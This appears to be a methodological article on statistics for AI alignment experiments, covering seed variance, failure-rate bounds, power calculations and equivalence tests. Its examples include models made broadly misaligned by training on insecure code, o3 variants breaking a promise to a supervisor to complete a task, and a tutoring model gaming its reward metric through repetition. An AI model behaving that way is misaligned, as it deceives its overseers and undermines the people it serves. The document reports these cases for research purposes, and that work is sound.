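| the bootstrap lower bound for the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 46% |
| the mean minus two SDs is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| at most 10% of the observed runs failed | 19 | 12 | 9% |
| the exact upper bound on the failure probability is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

Some of the excess failures in the last column are due to chance, because 30 runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. But across all 59 runs, 15 of the 27 recipes approved based on their mean failed more than 10% of the time. The bootstrap rule approved the same number of bad recipes. More runs didn't help, because they only make the estimate of the mean more precise.

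Subtracting two SDs worked well with 29 runs, but more recipes passed with five runs than with 59. Small samples often contain no failed run, so the SD comes out too small. The exact bound avoids this problem because it stays high until there are enough runs.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs fail, a study needs 59 runs without a failure. If 5% of runs failed, the chance of 59 clean runs would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows. For 58 runs it would be 5.1%. Choi and colleagues used a less strict standard in the table, 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail, which needs 22 clean runs. Showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail would take 459 clean runs.

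These are minimum numbers, and a good recipe can still miss the standard by bad luck. Under the 90% standard, a recipe tested with 59 runs can fail at most twice. A recipe that fails in 5% of runs would pass that test only 43% of the time, and would need 128 runs for an 80% chance of passing.

### What may carry over to alignment?

The failure rates probably don't carry over to other training setups. Many of the models were small, and they trained on at most 2,000 examples without learning-rate warmup. Fine-tuning is often unstable under these conditions. The rates also depended on the data. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data with the same optimiser settings. For Mistral-7B, changes to the recipe, including longer training and a lower learning rate, reduced failures from 21% to 2%.

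Failed runs affect safety most directly when developers are fine-tuning a detector, a model that screens the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. A detector from a failed run may flag nothing, which is also what a working detector would do if there were no problems to detect.

Failures also occurred when the model had to write answers instead of classifying. Qwen3-14B matched the reference answer 75% of the time on average, but 7 of its 59 runs fell below 70%. Only one fell below 50%, so most of these were narrow misses. Researchers who count failed runs should therefore choose the threshold in advance and publish every run's score, so that readers can tell narrow misses from collapses.

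### The average effect and the chance of a bad run

Suppose every model trained with recipe A gives bad answers 2% of the time. With recipe B, 95% of models give none, and the other 5% give bad answers 20% of the time. Recipe B has a lower average rate, 1%, but one in 20 of its models gives bad answers ten times as often as any model from recipe A.

In a study with five runs of recipe B, all five would produce clean models 77% of the time. The percentile interval and the t-interval for the recipe's average rate of bad answers would then both have zero width. But the exact upper bound on the chance of a bad run would be 45%, so if bad runs give 20% bad answers, the average could still be as high as 9%.

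The average effect suits a general claim about what a kind of training data tends to do, but the chance of a bad run matters more to a developer who retrains a model regularly and won't test each version thoroughly.

It is also hard to show that two recipes differ in how often they produce bad runs. Three of the four insecure-code models became misaligned and none of the four controls did. The exact 95% interval for the share of insecure-code runs that become misaligned is 19% to 99%. A permutation test that uses only the number of misaligned runs in each group gives a two-sided p-value of 0.14. Those three models are almost certainly misaligned, but four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often new runs would be.

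A developer who tests every model can discard the failures. If one run in five fails, as with RoBERTa-large, the developer needs 1.25 runs on average to get a model that passes. This works well when failure is obvious, such as when a detector does no better than chance, but much less well when a bad model misbehaves rarely. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts has a 45% chance of giving none in a test of 800 answers.

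## How many runs are enough, and what can a single run show?

The number of runs a study needs depends mainly on how large the effect is compared with the run SD. Researchers can calculate this number in advance by choosing a *power*, which is the chance that the study detects a real effect of a given size.

### Planning to detect an effect

Suppose a study runs each of two recipes n times and the run SD is σ. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and it counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% of studies to pass that threshold, the true effect Δ must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it, or 3.24 in total. Solving for n gives

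$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the formula becomes roughly 16(σ/Δ)².

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this formula after finding a run SD of 4.4 points in their Greek study. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. "We could not afford either," they write. Even the estimate of 11 is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the run SD implies a requirement of anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs.

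The formula assumes σ is known. A study that estimates σ from its own runs has to use a t-interval, which requires one or two more runs per recipe. The table gives the number of runs needed for 80% power.

| True effect | Runs per recipe, by the formula | Runs per recipe, with a t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 run SDs | 2 | 4 |
| 2 run SDs | 4 | 6 |
| 1 run SD | 16 | 17 |
| half a run SD | 63 | 64 |

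These numbers apply to the prompts used in the study. For a claim about new prompts, a study with too few prompts may be unable to reach the target. In the earlier invented study, the effect had an SD of 20 points across prompts, so with 50 prompts the standard error can't fall below 2.8 points. Even with unlimited runs, that study would have 80% power only for effects of about eight points or more.

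### Splitting a budget

Suppose a researcher comparing two recipes has a total budget that would cover sampling and judging 200,000 answers. One training run uses as much of it as 10,000 answers, and writing and checking a new prompt uses as much as 100. The SDs come from the earlier invented study: 5 points between runs, 20 between prompts, 40 between single answers, and 10 for variation specific to each combination of run and prompt. The last column uses the t multiplier for the combined standard error.

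| Runs per recipe | Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Standard error, points | 95% interval extends either side by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,176 | 9 | 5.1 | 21 points |
| 4 | 857 | 5 | 3.6 | 9 points |
| 8 | 303 | 2 | 2.9 | 6 points |
| 9 | 147 | 2 | 3.1 | 6 points |

The design with two runs per recipe has by far the most test data but the widest interval, because its standard error is larger and two runs give a poor estimate of the run SD. Designs with seven, eight or nine runs are almost equally precise, so the researcher doesn't need to know the costs exactly.

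The table uses few answers per prompt because, for a fixed number of answers, spreading them over more prompts also averages out the differences between prompts. Repeated answers are worth buying only when new prompts are expensive. Ignoring the quirks, the best number is about

$$K \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}}{R\,\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

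where R is the number of runs per recipe. With eight runs this gives 2.5. If prompts cost nothing, one answer per prompt is best.

When several interventions share one baseline recipe, the baseline should get extra runs because any error in its estimate affects every comparison. A standard rule is to give it √k times as many runs as each of k interventions, so twice as many when there are four.

### A nonsignificant difference is not equality

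Alignment researchers often claim that a change makes no difference, for example that a new training stage leaves safety intact. They often support the claim by reporting that the difference they measured wasn't statistically significant. But with two runs per recipe, almost no difference will be significant, so they are nearly guaranteed to get this result whether or not the recipes differ.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos make this mistake in one place, even though they measured the run SD. They trained one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on the same number drawn at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and they conclude that data selection "does nothing". With a run SD of 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the interval for the benefit of selection is about −12 to +13 points. They mention other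 research that found the same null result at a larger scale, so the conclusion may be right, but their comparison hardly supports it.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. Before the study, the researcher fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the recipes differ by at least δ, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests:

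1. Test whether the difference is above −δ.
2. Test whether it is below +δ.
3. Declare the recipes equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts off 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most about 5%, since the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once.

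A difference can be both statistically significant and negligible. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning BERT on a language inference task, using 25 matched pairs of runs. One learning rate was better by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero, but it is well inside a margin of one point, so the difference is negligible if differences smaller than one point don't matter.

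The unit of analysis matters as much here as for other intervals. Nadaf edited a model to remove its broad misalignment and tested whether the edit reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to write a bad character on request. The equivalence margin was 0.4 standard deviations. The interval for the difference fell within that margin when Nadaf counted 195 test items separately, but not when Nadaf grouped them by the 75 prompts they came from. Nadaf therefore reports that the test found no difference, but does not claim equivalence.

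### How many runs does equivalence need?

If the recipes are exactly equal, Knopov and Shvai show that 80% power to declare equivalence requires about

$$n \ge \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{17\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per recipe. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing at either end, which makes 20% in total. For the Greek study, showing that data selection changes the score by less than two points would take about 83 runs per recipe.

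Their main example is their own image-model study, which had two runs per method. They set the equivalence margin at 0.01 on a 0-to-1 score, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the new method's extra complexity. The estimated difference was 0.0056, and the 90% interval was almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01. In simulations with the same variance, tests with two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were equal. The study's failure to show equivalence is therefore very weak evidence that the methods differ.

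The comparison would have needed 12 runs per method for 80% power. Tightening the margin to 0.005 raises this to 45. With the original margin, if the true difference is the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method give 36% power, and reaching 80% takes about 42.

All these figures depend on a run SD estimated from four runs. Across the 95% interval for the variance, the required number of runs ranges from 4 to 3,542. Assuming that both methods have the same run SD narrows the range to 4 to about 430, which is still too wide to plan with.

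Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot of four to six runs per recipe. They tested this on their 1,000 image classifiers, using five pilot runs per recipe and then new runs for the real test. The pilot underestimated the variance in two-thirds of cases, and the planned 80% power was actually 66% with one margin and 60% with a tighter one. Planning with the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot variance, which multiplies the SD by about 1.3, raised the power to 80% and 78% but required about 50% more runs.

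If a training recipe fails only occasionally, five runs will often include no failure, so researchers comparing five runs per recipe could easily conclude that an unstable recipe is equivalent to a stable one.

### What one run per recipe supports

With one run per recipe, a prompt-level interval is valid for the difference between the two resulting models. A single run can also show that an outcome is possible, such as a recipe producing a badly misaligned model. If a recipe's only run produces such a model, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on how often the recipe does so is 5%, because a rarer outcome would appear in a single run less than 5% of the time. This bound holds only if the researchers didn't pick the run from several.

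The direction of a recipe's average effect is harder to establish. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs with two objectives, one rewarding accuracy and the other faithful reasoning, and measures how strongly each trained model's behaviour depends on its reasoning.

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

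Each of these six results was statistically significant by itself, but the accuracy objective produced both positive and negative ones. A researcher with one run of each objective could have found that rewarding faithfulness raised the measure by 0.18 or lowered it by 0.05, depending on the seeds. Across all six runs, the average difference between the objectives is 0.056, about the size of its standard error.

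### One treated state

Economists have the same problem when a single state changes its law and they compare it with states that didn't change theirs. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) explains why standard methods fail. The usual formula estimates the variance among treated units from those units alone. When there is only one, its outcome equals the treated average, so the formula gives a variance of zero.

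In simulated studies with 100 untreated units and no true effect, a test that should find an effect 5% of the time found one 84% of the time when there was only one treated unit. The rate was 35% with two treated units and 15% with five. Adding untreated units doesn't help, because the problem is the small number of treated units. Likewise, in a training study, a hundred runs of the baseline would give no direct evidence of how much a new recipe varies between runs.

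The economists Conley and Taber proposed a solution in 2011, which is to borrow the spread from the untreated units. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (2020) sets out the procedure. Applied to training runs, it would work like this:

1. Run the baseline many times, and calculate how far each run is from the baseline average.
2. Draw as many of these deviations, with replacement, as there are runs of the new recipe, and average them.
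3. Repeat this many times, to see how far luck alone could move the new recipe's average.
4. Check whether the observed difference is larger than nearly all of these averages.

An exact one-sided test at the 5% level doesn't assume that run scores are normally distributed, but with a single run of the new recipe it requires at least 19 baseline runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a t-interval works with fewer. For the interval to exclude zero, the new run must differ from the baseline average by 3.0 run-to-run standard deviations with five baseline runs, 2.4 with ten and 2.1 with twenty.

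Using the baseline's run SD to calculate an interval for a single run of a new recipe assumes that both recipes vary equally between runs. If the new recipe's run SD is twice as large, a nominal 95% interval covers the true effect only 67% of the time, even with unlimited baseline runs. The difference can be much larger. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, the run SD was about 0.06 points for the secure-code models and 2.5 points for the insecure-code models, so an interval for a single insecure-code run calculated from the secure-code SD would be about 40 times too narrow.

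Economists can partly correct for unequal variances. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes an extension by Ferman and Pinto that rescales the deviations when the variance depends on something observable, such as a state's population. The extension can't correct for an effect that varies for unknown reasons. A training study could similarly rescale for differences in the number of test answers, but not for an intervention that makes training less stable.

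MacKinnon and Webb, in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, studied a procedure that is essentially Conley and Taber's. It detected real effects well but could be unreliable when the treated groups were unusual. They proposed an alternative based on t-statistics, which usually gives fewer false positives, but not when there is only one treated group. When the treatment happened only once, every method seems to need an assumption about the spread.

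### Borrowing the spread from similar settings

Alignment researchers can also borrow from other interventions instead of the baseline. Nadaf did this when testing whether a fixed amount of bad training data does more harm when it covers four subjects. Nadaf trained a model on the four-subject mixture with three seeds, and built the comparison model by adding together the weight changes of four models, each trained on one subject with one seed. The mixture raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the comparison model did (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms).

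Nadaf estimated the variation from retraining by pooling the SD across seeds from every setting with two or three seeds. The pooled SD was 0.21 nats, and Nadaf assumed that settings with one seed vary by the same amount. Adding this to the variation between prompts gave an interval of 9.3 to 16.0 nats.

The assumption would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. The interval would reach zero only if the comparison model's run SD were about 6 nats, which is 30 times the pooled value. In Han's study, the run SDs for different datasets differed by a factor of up to 17, and even a mismatch that large wouldn't change the conclusion. The choice of measure raises a more serious doubt, because the difference became −9.2 nats when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers.

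This break-even calculation is useful for any single-run study. If each recipe has one run, the estimated effect is Δ and the prompt-level standard error is SE, the run SD that would make the interval just touch zero is

$$\sigma_{\text{break}} = \sqrt{\frac{(\Delta/1.96)^2 - SE^2}{2}}$$

Readers can compare this number with run SDs from similar studies and judge for themselves whether the result is safe.

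### Repeating one difficult setting

Researchers can use fewer runs by repeating only one setting that seems especially variable and treating its spread as an upper limit for the others. Højmark and colleagues did this in their study of reward-seeking, training one setting five times.

The five repeat runs are better at ruling out luck in training as the cause of a large gap between conditions than of a small one. In one test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. One copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. With about 300 samples per model, the SD between training runs would have to be 28 points for the confidence interval for this gap to reach zero, which is implausibly high. For an earlier checkpoint,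 the rates were 40% and 24%, and an SD of only 5 points would be enough. The repeats had an SD of 2 to 3 points, but the upper confidence limit for an SD from five runs is nearly three times the estimate, so the true SD could be above 5. The repeats therefore can't rule out that the 16-point gap was due to luck in training.

The approach assumes that the repeated setting is among the most variable. This may not hold for o3, because the repeats used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The rates in the repeated setting were also near 85%, which leaves less room for variation. If a new seed shifts a model's log-odds by a fixed amount, the spread in percentage points is about twice as large at a rate of 50% as at 85%. It would be better to repeat a setting with a rate near 50%.

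### Treating related interventions as replications

A study that tries many interventions once each can estimate their average effect. The analyst treats each intervention's effect as one observation and computes a t-interval from these observations. Their spread includes both chance variation in training and real differences between the interventions, so the analyst doesn't need to separate them. This method requires the interventions to be roughly a random sample of the kind the claim is about, and the interval doesn't show which individual interventions worked.

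Kirouane and Petrocheilos used similar reasoning for the effect that persisted in their repeat runs, a 6.9-point difference in accuracy between models trained with and without a second phase of training. A permutation test over the 15 models gave p = 0.0008. The test assumes that no other difference between the models, such as the quality of their data, is correlated with the second phase.

This approach can fail if the interventions share a control run. Suppose the run SD is five points and a study compares 13 interventions, one run each, with controls. If each intervention has its own control run, the standard error of the average effect from run-to-run variation is 2.0 points. If all 13 share a single control run, it is 5.2 points, because chance variation in that run shifts every comparison by the same amount. This shift doesn't change how much the 13 estimates differ from one another,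 so an interval based on their spread would miss it.

### Are repeated runs affordable?

Repeating a run is often infeasible for pretraining and long reinforcement learning runs, but many alignment studies fine-tune small models for minutes or hours. Repeating a run can also take less time than acting on a wrong conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building five more datasets to fix an accuracy problem before they checked the effect of the seed. They recommend doing that check first.

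A developer who cannot afford the full number of runs can repeat only the last, cheap stage of training and state that the earlier stages were held fixed. Another option is to repeat the experiment on a smaller model, which gives a rough estimate of the run SD if the SD is assumed to be similar for the larger model.

Researchers can also use the same number of runs to repeat fewer combinations of model and dataset. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 combinations once each, but could have trained 26 combinations four times each. Their design is better for describing average patterns across many datasets, but four repeats would support firmer claims about particular combinations.

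Changing the measure sometimes helps more than adding runs. In the Greek study, accuracy depended heavily on the seed, but the language of reasoning did not. None of the original model's 1,000 reasoning traces were in Greek, so it is clear even without a confidence interval that fine-tuning caused the switch to Greek. The result held in the other three models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released, which reasoned in Greek in 97–98% of traces.

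A second objection, that large effects need no statistics, holds here. It is also convincing when researchers understand why the effect occurs. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a model to score well on a measure of good tutoring. Its score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but teachers' ratings of its lessons fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The measure scored each teaching decision separately and averaged the results, so repeating the best decision gave the highest score, and the fine-tuned model did this in every case. A new seed might change the size of the drop in ratings, but training that succeeds on this measure will push a model towards repetition.

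Without such an explanation, a difference has to be large compared with the run SD. Two single runs of the same recipe differ by more than 2.8 run SDs about 5% of the time. In the Greek study, 2.8 run SDs is 12 points, which is larger than many published effects. A researcher who has never repeated a run doesn't know the run SD, and so doesn't know this threshold.

Even when an effect is obvious in one run, its typical size is still unknown. If Drake and Eberstadt had used only their fourth seed, they might have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

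The objection can't support a claim that an intervention is harmless, because in that case there is no large effect. Such a claim needs an equivalence test, which can take more runs than almost any other comparison if the margin is strict.
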